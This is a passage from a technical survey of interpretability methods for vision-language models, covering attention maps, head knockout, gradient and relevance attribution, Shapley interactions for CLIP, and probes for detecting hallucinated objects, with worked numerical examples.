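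One remedy is to divide the attention map for the question by the map for a generic request to describe the picture, as Jiarui Zhang and colleagues do in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025). If a patch of wall has a weight of 0.20 in both maps, its ratio is 1. If the dog's patch goes from 0.02 in the generic map to 0.06 in the question's map, its ratio is 3, and the dog stands out. But when the dog is the main subject of the photograph, the generic request draws attention to it too, so the division removes some of the signal.

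The mixing of information between patches, described earlier, also means that a patch with high attention can supply information about another part of the image. High attention on a water bowl could mean that the model is using information about the dog lying next to it, and high attention on the dog could mean that it is using information about the room. In a shared sequence, the mixing continues inside the language model, so the problem gets worse in deeper layers, which also tend to have the tidiest maps.

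Then there are the value vectors. What a head adds to token $t$ is

$$\sum_j a_{tj}\,W_O v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ and $W_O$ is a matrix that converts the head's output into an update of the embedding. The map shows only $a_{tj}$. If a sink has a weight of 0.6 and its converted value has length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.06. A dog patch with a weight of 0.1 and a converted value of length 2 contributes 0.2, over three times as much, yet looks six times dimmer. Length isn't enough either, since the update may point in a direction that has no effect on the logit for "dog", or lowers it.

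In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights explain the predictions of text models. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention Is Not Explanation*, showed that very different attention weights could lead to the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found that the weights were a noisy indicator of which inputs mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*, pointing out that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, and that weights someone has altered for a single example are not weights that training would have produced. Their reply left attention as a possible explanation, but it did not justify accepting an attention map without testing it.

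### Heads and layers that find the right region

The best argument for attention maps is that some of them locate objects very well. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs a Few Attention Heads for Visual Grounding* (2025), Seil Kang and colleagues took the heads that gave the image a lot of attention overall and kept those whose attention formed compact clusters. Three of the thousands of heads in a model located described objects about as well as models fine-tuned for the task. The selection needs no human-drawn boxes, so its success can't come from choosing heads that match the correct answers.

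Liu and colleagues claim that models often attend to the right evidence while giving the wrong answer, which they call "seeing but not believing". They divided the questions in VisualCOT, a dataset with marked evidence regions, by whether the model had answered correctly. In both groups, tokens in the evidence region received more attention in the deeper layers than other image tokens did. Their examples include a model that refused to answer although the evidence was in the image, one that named something that wasn't there, and one that gave only half the answer.

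The measurements don't fully support the first half of that phrase. A model can attend to the right line of a receipt and still misread the digits, in which case it has not seen the evidence in any useful sense. The layers with focused attention maps may also contribute little to the answer. Liu and colleagues describe roughly layers 16 to 26 as focused. In the *ViCA* experiment on the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5-7B, most of the eight layers that preserved nearly all its performance were in the first half of the network. The two results come from different tasks, but together they suggest that the layers with the most focused maps need not be the ones that form the answer.

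To put the maps to use, Liu and colleagues built a method called VEA, which darkens the parts of the picture that the model attends to least and asks the question again. It averages attention over the best tenth of the layers. If a patch is more than ten times as bright as every neighbour, the method replaces it with the neighbours' average, and then it blurs the map. Each pixel is multiplied by

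$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde e$$

where $\tilde e$ is the cleaned map's value at that pixel and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A pixel with a map value of 1 stays as it was, and one with a value of 0 loses half its brightness.

Across eight models, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 3.6 to 11.1 points, averaging 5.7. Telling the models in words to attend to the evidence raised or lowered the score by less than one point. Liu and colleagues had technical trouble extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, so they used maps from Qwen2.5-VL for them. The gains for those models, including the largest, for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, therefore cannot show that the models located the evidence themselves. The four Qwen and Gemma models, which used their own maps, still gained 5.5 points on average.

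The attention of these models picks out pixels that help with the question, which is evidence of localisation and useful for improving answers. It is much weaker evidence of how the model reached its original answer. If darkening the rest of a receipt fixes a wrong total, the model had not made good use of the region left bright the first time.

### Whether the answer depends on those heads

Attention knockout tests a head's influence by setting its weights on chosen tokens to zero and increasing the remaining weights to compensate. In *WISH*, Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six generative models. For each object word in a caption, they selected a set of heads, stopped those heads from attending to any of the image at the position that predicts the word, and measured how much the word's log-probability fell. They tried several ways of choosing the heads and always blocked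 the same number.

Their own selection method uses gradients to estimate how far each head's attention to the image raises the word's logit. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, blocking the heads it chose lowered the word's log-probability by 0.21 to 0.88, depending on the model, which is a cut in probability of about 19% to 59%. Blocking random sets of heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04. The method's lead is not very surprising, because its score approximates the effect that the test measures. More relevant here, blocking localising heads, chosen because their attention fell inside the object's true outline, had on average at most 37% of the effect of blocking the gradient-selected heads. The same was true of heads chosen because they attended strongly to the image as a whole.

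In other experiments, localising heads matter a lot, at least when the task is to localise. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) selected 20 heads by how strongly they attended from the answer to the target region. It then masked them on RefCOCO, a benchmark in which a model has to find the object that a phrase describes. Accuracy fell far more than when random heads were masked, in all four models tested.

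These findings are compatible if locating an object and naming it depend on partly different heads. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this. It measured each head's effect by activation patching, which copies a head's output from one run of the model into another. A handful of heads accounted for nearly all the effect in each task. But the 50 most important heads for localisation and for classification had only 20 in common in LLaVA-7B, 15 in LLaVA-13B and 18 in InternVL. A head that matters for locating a dog may therefore have little effect on whether the word "dog" appears in a caption.

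Kadir and Sonntag add that the query position matters here too. They blocked their sets of 100 heads from attending to the image while Qwen3-VL-8B answered multiple-choice questions about what a photograph showed. Blocking the sets chosen by attention from words that referred to an object, as in "Find the truck", lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 0.12, much more than blocking any of 250 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Blocking the sets chosen by attention from the last token of the prompt had no more effect than blocking random ones. This raises doubts about the many heat maps read from the last token, which is a natural choice because the model produces its answer there.

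Another test was steering, in which researchers force heads to attend to one part of the picture and check whether the answer follows. It often did, but no selected set of heads steered the answer better than random heads from the same layers. The random sets varied so widely in their effect that comparing a selected set with just one of them, as earlier work had done, could make almost any set look special or useless. Changing the answer by steering some heads does not mean that the model uses those heads without steering.

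Attention is more informative when researchers first choose heads by their effect. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied pictures that contradict what a model learned in training. They found heads whose activity shifted the answer towards the picture or towards the model's prior knowledge. The attention of those heads located the influential image regions more precisely than gradient-based methods did. Intervening on the heads establishes that they affect the answer, and the attention map then shows which image regions they attended to.

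Without that step, attention is a poor way to detect errors. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that objects the models had invented drew as much visual attention as real ones in the middle and later layers. The sharpness of an attention map also had almost no correlation with correctness in the three model families that Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) studied in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*.

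How much a model relies on the regions it attends to also varies from one picture to the next. On V* Bench, as described earlier, masking the regions that one model attended to most cut its accuracy by more than half. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) report less consistent results in *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous*. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary, they often found cases in which no single attended region was necessary. The model may still have used the regions in those cases. If a photograph shows three dogs and the question is whether there is a dog, painting out any one leaves the answer at "yes", even if the model used all three. To tell whether the regions were redundant or unused, a researcher would have to remove them together as well as one at a time.

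### Tidy attention with no effect

The clearest case of attention that looks right and does nothing comes from a model that grades pain in sheep. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, built it around a clinical scale that vets use, with descriptions such as "ears rotated backward". The attention runs the opposite way from the maps above, from regions of the face to pieces of text. Each eye, ear or nose attends to four descriptions of that body part, and the result is added to what the model has already extracted from the pixels:

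$$z=h+\gamma\odot u,\qquad u=\sum_{c}\alpha_c\,W_v t_c$$

Here $h$ is the embedding of the region's appearance, $t_c$ is the embedding of description $c$, $\alpha_c$ is the description's attention weight, and $W_v$ turns $t_c$ into a value vector. The gate $\gamma$ is a vector of learned numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the text gets through, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication.

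Removing a clinical description barely changed the model's output, even though by the usual standards the model seemed to be using the clinical terms. Ear regions attended to ear descriptions and eye regions to eye descriptions, the gate stayed partly open with a mean of 0.41, and the system could produce a fluent sentence that named the clinical signs. But when Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán removed one description at a time from a region and ran the model again, the logit of the predicted pain level changed by about 0.0001, while the logits ranged from about 1 to 10. The description with the largest effect agreed with the predicted pain level in only 28 of 86 regions.

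This is because the weights were nearly fixed. The designers had blocked each region from attending to descriptions of other body parts, and that rule created nearly all the pattern in the map. The four permitted descriptions each got a weight close to 0.25, so the sum $u$ was about the same for every sheep. The gate could stay open because a constant does no harm. Removing descriptions one by one might understate their effect if they overlap, but a version of the model without any attention to text had a Cohen's kappa (agreement with the human labels beyond chance) only 0.010 lower.

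Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also built a version that based its decision only on scores for the clinical signs. This lowered kappa from 0.578 to 0.524 and guaranteed that the scores affected the output, but not that they measured the signs they were named after. When the researchers trained this version without labels for the individual signs, its accuracy on those signs fell from 0.801 to 0.109, while its agreement on pain stayed the same. An intervention would have shown that the model depended on a score called "ear rotated", even though that score no longer tracked rotated ears.

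The sheep model is small and its attention unusually uniform, so we can't infer from it how often large generative models behave this way. But it does show that a sensible-looking map isn't sufficient evidence of grounding. An attention map is evidence of where a model could have read information. If a head gives a token zero weight, it cannot have read that token directly in that layer, although the information may have arrived by another route. A high weight doesn't establish that the answer depended on the token, and testing that requires blocking the attention or changing the pixels.

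## Attribution maps from gradients, relevance and feature interactions

An attribution method takes one output number that the researcher picks, such as the logit of "dog", and divides it, or a change in it, among the image tokens. Attention maps can't be tied to a chosen word in this way. At the position where a model writes "dog", the attention weights are the same whether the researcher is asking why "dog" got a high logit or why "cat" got a low one.

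### Gradients and relevance

The gradient of a logit with respect to an input is the rate at which the logit changes when the input changes slightly. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017 for image classifiers, multiplies gradients by the features they refer to. In the version that Wahba and colleagues ran on generative models, image token $j$ gets the score

$$M_j=\sum_c\Big[\frac{\partial o}{\partial z_{j,c}}\,z_{j,c}\Big]_+$$

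where $o$ is the logit of the chosen word, $z_{j,c}$ is entry $c$ of the token's embedding as it enters the language model, and $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into zero. An entry of 2 with a gradient of 0.5 adds 1 to the score. This assumes that the logit would keep falling at the same rate if the entry shrank all the way to zero.

That assumption fails when the logit levels off. Suppose it rises by 1 as the evidence for a dog, $x$, goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the dog gets no credit. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

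$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial o\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full rise. The scores for all inputs add up to the difference between the logits for the real picture and the baseline, but each score depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a black image, the black pixels of a black dog score zero however much the model relied on them, because $x_i-x'_i$ is zero. The method also needs many runs of the model. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.2 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5, against 0.66 for Grad-CAM.

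Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) applied gradients to the attention weights. In the version Wahba and colleagues used, the method multiplies each weight by its gradient, adds up the heads, keeps the positive part, and follows the result through the layers much as attention rollout does:

$$\bar A^{(\ell)}=\Big[\sum_h A^{(\ell,h)}\odot\frac{\partial o}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}}\Big]_+,\qquad R^{(\ell)}=R^{(\ell-1)}+\bar A^{(\ell)}R^{(\ell-1)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I$$

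With gradient weighting, a head that attends to a blank wall adds nothing to the map if the logit doesn't depend on that attention weight. The gradient also accounts for the value vectors. For the weight $a_{tj}$ it is $g\cdot W_Ov_j$, where $g$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's update of token $t$, so an attention sink with a tiny value vector gets a tiny gradient. Like rollout, the method still assumes that everything in a layer other than attention passes information straight through.

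AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues in 2024, covers the whole network. It starts with the logit as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it backwards, giving each input a share in proportion to its contribution. For a linear step $y_k=\sum_i x_iw_{ik}$, the rule is

$$R_i=\sum_k\frac{x_iw_{ik}}{y_k+\varepsilon}\,R_k$$

with a small $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero. If contributions of 6 and 2 make up an output of 8 that has a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1. AttnLRP adds rules for the softmax and for the product of attention weights and values, where it splits the relevance equally between the two. These rules keep the total roughly constant from layer to layer, but an unequal split would do that too and would produce a different map.

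### TAM and DEX-AR

Captions raise a further problem, because each word depends on the words before it. In an example from *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a caption by Qwen2-VL-2B mentions a plate and then a fork, and the map for "fork" highlights the plate as well. The paper's method, TAM, tries to subtract this interference from earlier words.

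TAM computes the dot product of each image token's embedding after the last layer with the vector that the model uses to score the word. It sets negative values to zero to get a map $A$. A second map, the interference map $E$, is a weighted average of the maps for all earlier words, with more weight on related words. TAM subtracts $sE$ from $A$, choosing $s$ by least squares, and smooths the result. For example, if $A$ for the word "fork" is 4 on the plate and 5 on the fork, and $E$ is 6 on the plate and 1 on the fork, then $s=(4\cdot6+5\cdot1)/(6^2+1^2)=0.78$. The subtraction leaves −0.7 on the plate, which becomes zero, and 4.2 on the fork.

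On COCO captions, this raised the overlap between the maps and outlines drawn by people from 21.2% to 27.4%. Li and colleagues chose to measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, arguing that changing the picture makes the model write different text, which invalidates the comparison. Other researchers avoid this problem by keeping the original words fixed and tracking their probability.

A more serious problem is that no part of the model reads the image tokens after the last layer, so erasing them there would not change the caption. TAM therefore shows what can be decoded at each image position, much as a probe does, and "fork" may be decodable from a patch that the model never used to write the word. The subtraction, which Li and colleagues call "estimated causal inference", is a regression between maps and involves no intervention. It can also remove real evidence. If a caption mentions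 a horse and then its bridle, the pixels that support "bridle" may already be bright in the map for "horse" and so be subtracted. AttnLRP outperformed TAM when Ky and colleagues altered image and text together, although AttnLRP's overlap with outlined objects in Li and colleagues' test was only 9.9%.

DEX-AR, by Bousselham and colleagues, applies the model's output step to the embedding at each layer, a technique called the logit lens, to get a provisional logit for the word. It then computes the gradient of that logit with respect to that layer's attention on each image token. It weights each head by how much its largest gradient on the image exceeds its largest gradient on the text, and ignores heads where it does not. A similar comparison determines how much each word contributes to a map for a whole answer.

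Word weights account for most of DEX-AR's improvement in distinguishing object words from connecting words. Bousselham and colleagues built answers such as "I see a … as well as a …", in which they knew which words named objects. A signal-to-noise score comparing the two kinds of words rose from 9.2 to 89.3 with the word weights alone and to 96.1 with the head weights added. On PASCAL VOC photographs, DEX-AR's maps for LLaVA-1.5 overlapped the objects by 36.3%, against 28.9% for Grad-CAM. These overlap figures are best-case results for both methods, since the researchers used the cut-off for each map that gave the best overlap with the human outline.

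DEX-AR's map uses the gradients without the attention weights. This keeps attention sinks out, but the map then shows where *more* attention would raise the logit, which can differ from where the model got its information. Suppose a head gives the dog's patch a weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 5, and a cushion's patch a weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 1. The dog looks five times brighter on the map, even though weight times gradient is 0.005 for the dog and 0.4 for the cushion.

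### WISH

WISH, which Wahba and colleagues published in November 2026, selects heads before it draws anything. It is the source of the knockout results described earlier, in which heads that located objects well often had little effect on the word. Its score estimates what would happen to the word's provisional logit if one head could no longer attend to a set $R$ of image tokens:

$$\Delta(R)=o^{\ell}-o^{\ell}_{\text{blocked}}$$

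Here $o^{\ell}$ is the logit-lens value at the head's own layer $\ell$. After blocking, the softmax shares the head's lost weight among the remaining tokens in proportion to what they had. To avoid rerunning the layer for each of more than a thousand heads, Wahba and colleagues assume that the logit changes at a constant rate as each weight changes. With $a_k$ for the weight on token $k$ and $G_k$ for its gradient, this gives

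$$\Delta(R)\approx\frac{\sum_{j\in R}a_j\,(G_j-\bar G)}{1-\sum_{j\in R}a_j},\qquad \bar G=\sum_k a_kG_k$$

Suppose a head has attention weights of 0.3 on the dog, 0.2 on the wall and 0.5 on the question, with gradients of 4, 1 and 0. The mean gradient $\bar G$ is 1.4, and blocking the dog should lower the logit by 0.3 × 2.6 / 0.7 = 1.11. Recalculating the mean without the dog gives the same result. The weights on the wall and the question grow to 0.29 and 0.71, so the mean gradient falls to 0.29, and 1.4 − 0.29 = 1.11.

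For each head, WISH blocks only the image tokens for which $a_j(G_j-\bar G)$ is positive. Blocking the whole image would let evidence for and against the word cancel, and an important head could score close to zero. WISH then sorts the heads by score and keeps those that come before the scores stop falling steeply and level off. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, this kept 71 of 1,024 heads. A filter removes isolated bright patches from the selected heads' positive gradients, and the final map combines these gradients, giving higher-ranked heads more weight.

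The approximation is very accurate, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.999 between estimated and exact knockout scores in each of the six models tested. Exact knockouts take only about 1.5 times as long for a single word, so someone checking one important word could run them directly. The approximation is 11 to 13 times faster when there are many words to process at once.

But the score measures the effect on the logit at the head's own layer, and later layers may cancel that effect. When Wahba and colleagues instead ranked heads by how much blocking each one alone changed the final log-probability, the overlap between maps and objects fell by 7.8 points. This may be because blocking one head changes little when others supply the same information. Blocking all the selected heads together gives stronger evidence. On COCO, this lowered the word's final log-probability by 0.53 to 1.75,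 and blocking the heads that DEX-AR would choose had about two-thirds of that effect.

This validates the choice of heads but not the maps built from them, which, like DEX-AR's, leave out the attention weights. Wahba and colleagues tested the maps separately by removing or restoring the marked pixels, and WISH beat TAM and DEX-AR in 40 of 48 comparisons. They also measured how well the maps overlapped with the named object on PASCAL VOC, where WISH beat every other method on all six models, by 1.1 to 10.3 points. Its overlap averaged 36.6%, compared with 17.4% for maps built the same way from random heads. However, only 38.5% of the heat fell inside the object.

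In a smaller comparison on 150 photographs, the results depended heavily on the measure. EAGLE treats the model as a black box and searches for pieces of the image that raise the word's probability when kept and lower it when removed. It needs about 4,100 runs of the model per word and takes at least 2,600 times as long as WISH.

| Model | Hottest point inside object: WISH | Hottest point inside object: EAGLE | Overlap: WISH | Overlap: EAGLE |
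|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.5% | 85.3% | 45.8% | 20.0% |
| BakLLaVA | 82.7% | 77.6% | 46.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.5% | 68.1% | 29.1% | 13.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 21.6% | 73.0% | 20.4% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 33.9% | 75.9% | 30.1% | 16.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 33.6% | 76.6% | 30.4% | 15.7% |

WISH covers more of the object on every model, but on the four newer ones its brightest point is usually outside the object.

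The maps can help explain a mistake. LLaVA-1.5 described a knife in a pie tin, and the map for "knife" marked a pair of scissors. It also described a woman walking by in a picture of a cake display that contained no woman, and the map for "woman" marked the top of the image. WISH rescales every map, so a map has a bright region even when nothing in the picture supports the word.

### The map for "a" and the object that follows

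WISH's maps also mark image regions for words that name nothing. In a caption about a woman leading a horse, the map for the "a" before "horse" already marks the horse. Wahba and colleagues call this look-ahead grounding and tested it on 2,984 nouns in captions that introduced at least two objects. They replaced the pixels marked for the "a" with a plain average colour and measured how far the log-probability of "horse" fell. They then subtracted the average fall from replacing the pixels marked for the caption's other function words, such as the "a" before "woman".

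The difference averaged 0.52, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.62, and it was positive for all seven mapping methods tested. Replacing the marked pixels also made the function word itself less likely. The models therefore appear to use the horse's pixels before they write "horse". They may already have selected the noun, or they may only need to detect that there is one animal to write "a" and not "two". The effect on the maps is small, since they overlapped the upcoming object only 2.7 points more than they overlapped the other objects.

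This affects how researchers score other methods. Li and colleagues count any heat for words like "a" and "the" as an error, so a map can score worse for showing evidence the model used.

### Following evidence through written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, evidence from the image may reach the answer through that text. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the important region is a police officer's cap. The model writes words such as "wearing" and "badge", and the answer then draws on those words. The cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches when scored by its direct contribution to the answer, 51st when scored by the single strongest route, and 2nd when scored by the sum of all routes.

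Their method, VTRACE, gives each pair of tokens a direct score, based on attention and on how well the earlier token's value vector matches the update to the later one. It first subtracts the average value vector of the earlier token's modality, image or text, so that only what distinguishes that token counts. With these scores in a matrix $\hat W$, the total over all routes is

$$R=\gamma\hat W+\gamma^2\hat W^2+\gamma^3\hat W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma\hat W)^{-1}-I$$

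where $\gamma$ sets how much longer routes count. The series ends because a token can influence only later tokens. Ten weak routes of strength 0.02 add up to 0.20, more than one route of 0.15, which is how the cap can rise so far.

Text tokens tend to outrank image tokens when both are ranked together, so VTRACE also adjusts the balance between them. It measures how much the log-probability of the response drops without the image ($D_I$), without the text ($D_T$) and without either ($D_{IT}$), and credits the image with $\tfrac12(D_I+D_{IT}-D_T)$. Drops of 4, 3 and 5 would give the image 3 and the text 2, so the image's share would be 60%. Yuan and colleagues report that VTRACE has better average insertion and deletion scores than seven other methods. The image's share comes from intervening on the inputs, but its division among patches still comes from internal weights. The method also discards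 negative contributions, so it can't show evidence that counted against the answer.

### Why contrastive models need pairs

CLIP scores a picture and a caption together, with no separate logit for "dog", so the contribution of a dog's pixels depends on the caption. Those pixels should raise the score for "a dog on a sofa" and may lower it for "an empty sofa".

The simplest map compares each patch's vector with the caption's vector. CLIP was never trained to match patch vectors to words, and these maps have two well-known faults. First, Darcet and colleagues found that in large vision encoders, some plain background patches have unusually long vectors and hold information about the whole image. Such patches can match a caption about a dog elsewhere in the image. Second, the maps can be inverted, with the background brighter than the object. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that an object's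 word often has low similarity to the object's own patches.

CLIP Surgery corrects this by changing the encoder. It makes patches in the later layers attend to patches with similar value vectors, and it subtracts the part of the similarity that many texts share. The resulting maps are cleaner, but they describe the altered computation rather than the one that produced CLIP's original score. Grad-ECLIP does not change the encoder and uses the gradient of the similarity score to weight each patch's value vector. It can produce an image map or a word ranking, but neither links a particular word to a particular region.

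Möller and colleagues (2024) obtain that link from the form of the score, a dot product of two encoders. For a reference image $x_0$ and a reference caption $c_0$,

$$\big(f(x)-f(x_0)\big)\cdot\big(g(c)-g(c_0)\big)=\sum_{i,j}(x-x_0)_i\,\big(J_f^{\top}J_g\big)_{ij}\,(c-c_0)_j$$

where $J_f$ and $J_g$ are each encoder's gradients, averaged along the path from the reference as in integrated gradients. Each term on the right belongs to one part of the image and one part of the caption. The left side, multiplied out, is the score for the real pair, minus the two scores with one side replaced by its reference, plus the score for both references. The method thus removes whatever the picture or the caption contributes on its own.

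### Two words and two regions

Shapley interaction values use the same four-term pattern, but they hide actual parts of the input and rerun the model. Take the words "dog" and "sofa" and the two regions that show them. These are invented similarity scores for every combination:

| Words kept | No region | Dog region | Sofa region | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
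| "dog" | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| "sofa" | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

With everything else hidden, the interaction between the dog region and "dog" is 0.23 − 0.11 − 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.10. With the sofa region and "sofa" also present, it is 0.31 − 0.19 − 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.07. It is 0.10 when only one of them is present. The Shapley interaction index averages over these contexts, giving equal weight to each number of extra parts, so the result is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.07)/3 = 0.09. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

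| | "dog" | "sofa" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog region | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Sofa region | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An ordinary Shapley value gives each part a single number, its average effect on the score over every order in which the parts could be added. Here it is about 0.04 for the dog region and 0.06 for the sofa region. A map of those numbers would make the sofa look more important and hide that the dog region strongly supports "dog" but counts against "sofa".

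Testing every combination of four parts takes 16 model runs. A CLIP model with 49 patches and a ten-word caption has $2^{59}$ combinations, so researchers have to sample. Baniecki and colleagues do this with FIxLIP, from *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025). FIxLIP mainly uses Banzhaf interactions, which in their basic form weight every context equally and would give 0.0925 for the dog pair above. In the experiments, FIxLIP used about two million model runs per explanation. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) reports better explanations than those from FIxLIP's original estimator with 1,000 to 100,000 runs.

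These values are computed by hiding parts of the input, so they are closer than gradients to a test of what CLIP relies on. They still depend on CLIP's output for images with missing patches and captions with missing words, which were rare in its training data.

### Shapley values as a warning signal

For generative models, Shapley methods usually attribute an answer to regions or tokens one at a time. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) hides whole objects and measures how much the model's reply changes, which requires no access to the model's internals. Because the method compares entire replies, a high value for a dog in the image means that hiding the dog changed the reply somewhere, not necessarily at the word "dog".

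Samyoun, Xiao and Du (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Multi-Object Hallucination and Bias Detection in Vision-Language Models*, use Shapley values to flag objects that a model has invented. Attention often fails to separate invented objects from real ones, which Samyoun and colleagues attribute to the language prior. Their system, SHAPLENS, combines information from several layers and estimates Shapley values with Kernel SHAP, which scores many random subsets of the input and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Across four models on the COCO and ADE datasets, it improved detection accuracy by 8–12% over the best alternatives, and F1, which balances missed objects against false alarms, by 10–14%. These gains show that SHAPLENS is a better detector, but they don't establish that each map shows why the model named an object, because scores can differ between invented and real objects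 without accurately explaining either.

Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly each token pulls the answer towards what the model would say from the text alone in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*. On a benchmark built to expose language priors, accuracy fell from 96% in the tenth of answers with the lowest bias scores to 15% in the tenth with the highest, and the score identified prior-driven errors with an AUROC of 0.835. The score counts the image's contribution only when it moves the answer away from the text-only guess. If the question already suggests a dog and the model recognises one in the image, the image's contribution isn't counted, so a high score doesn't show that the model ignored the image.

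### Testing maps against random weights

A map may look right because it follows the image's own edges and shapes, whatever the model has learned. To check for this, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that barely changes can't be explaining what the model learned. In image classifiers, Grad-CAM passed this test, but guided backpropagation, a method known for its crisp outlines, failed. Integrated gradients maps kept much of the image's structure even with random weights, partly because the method's formula multiplies by the input.

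Those results may not carry over to generative models, where Grad-CAM often uses a different layer and the target is one word in a sentence. Wahba and colleagues report no such check for WISH, and the main experiments on TAM and DEX-AR measure localisation or the effect of changing pixels. WISH's comparison with random heads is a partial substitute, but those heads keep their trained weights. A fuller test would randomise the language model while leaving the image encoder intact, rebuild the maps with the same filtering, and measure how far the 36.6% overlap falls. If the overlap stayed well above that of random maps, the encoder and the filtering would account for part of the apparent grounding.

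## Probing hidden states for objects and for errors

A probe tests what someone could learn from a model's hidden states, the vectors that represent each token partway through the network. To build one for dogs, a researcher runs the model on pictures with and without dogs and records the hidden state $h$ of one token at one layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B this is a list of 4,096 numbers. The researcher then fits a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

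$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 when there is a dog and close to 0 when there isn't. The model itself doesn't change. The test has to use new pictures, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels at all if it has fewer training examples than weights.

A probe that succeeds on new pictures shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but the model may never use it, as with the colour pairings in CLIP's image vectors. Similarly, *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination* (2026) found that a common way of editing hidden states in generative models to suppress invented objects shifted the word probabilities slightly but often left the model's choice of word unchanged.

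### Controls for a probe

If a model is nearly always right about dogs and often wrong about forks, a probe for errors could do well by recognising which object the question mentions, without any information about the picture.

Random labels are the standard way to check how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang introduced this check for text models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones has a selectivity of 5 points. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

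*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one, so the control measures the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are a poor match for the real task because the best way to solve them is pure memorisation.

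Shuffling the real labels within groups gives a stricter control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of text models, shuffled the success and failure labels among hidden states at the same position in the text. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn only how often each position led to success. The real probes had a higher AUROC, by 0.284 on average in one model and 0.263 in the other. For questions about images, the equivalent control shuffles the right and wrong labels among questions about the same object. Researchers can also test the probe on object classes absent from its training data, or check whether it beats a classifier trained on the text alone.

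To test whether the model uses the information, which these controls don't show, researchers remove the probe's direction $w$ from the hidden state, replacing $h$ with $h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}w$, and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may still have used the information, because other directions can hold a copy. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore argues that removing a single direction does not test whether the information is necessary. Training a new probe after the removal shows whether a copy remains.

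### Reading words from image tokens

The logit lens, which DEX-AR uses to get a word's provisional logit at an earlier layer, needs no training. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, applied it to image tokens, where the model never has to produce a word. For an object $o$ they computed

$$c_o=\max_{\ell,\,i}\ \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,h_\ell(k_i)\big)_o$$

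where $h_\ell(k_i)$ is the hidden state of image token $i$ at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the word scores. If the token for one patch gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 at some layer and no other token does better, then $c_{\text{dog}}$ is 0.6.

Objects in the picture tended to score higher than objects the model had invented. In captions for 5,000 COCO photographs, this score separated real objects from invented ones better than the probability the model assigned to each object's word when generating it. Mean average precision, which is higher when real objects rank above invented ones, was 22% higher with this score than with that probability for LLaVA-1.5, and 47% higher for an older model, InstructBLIP.

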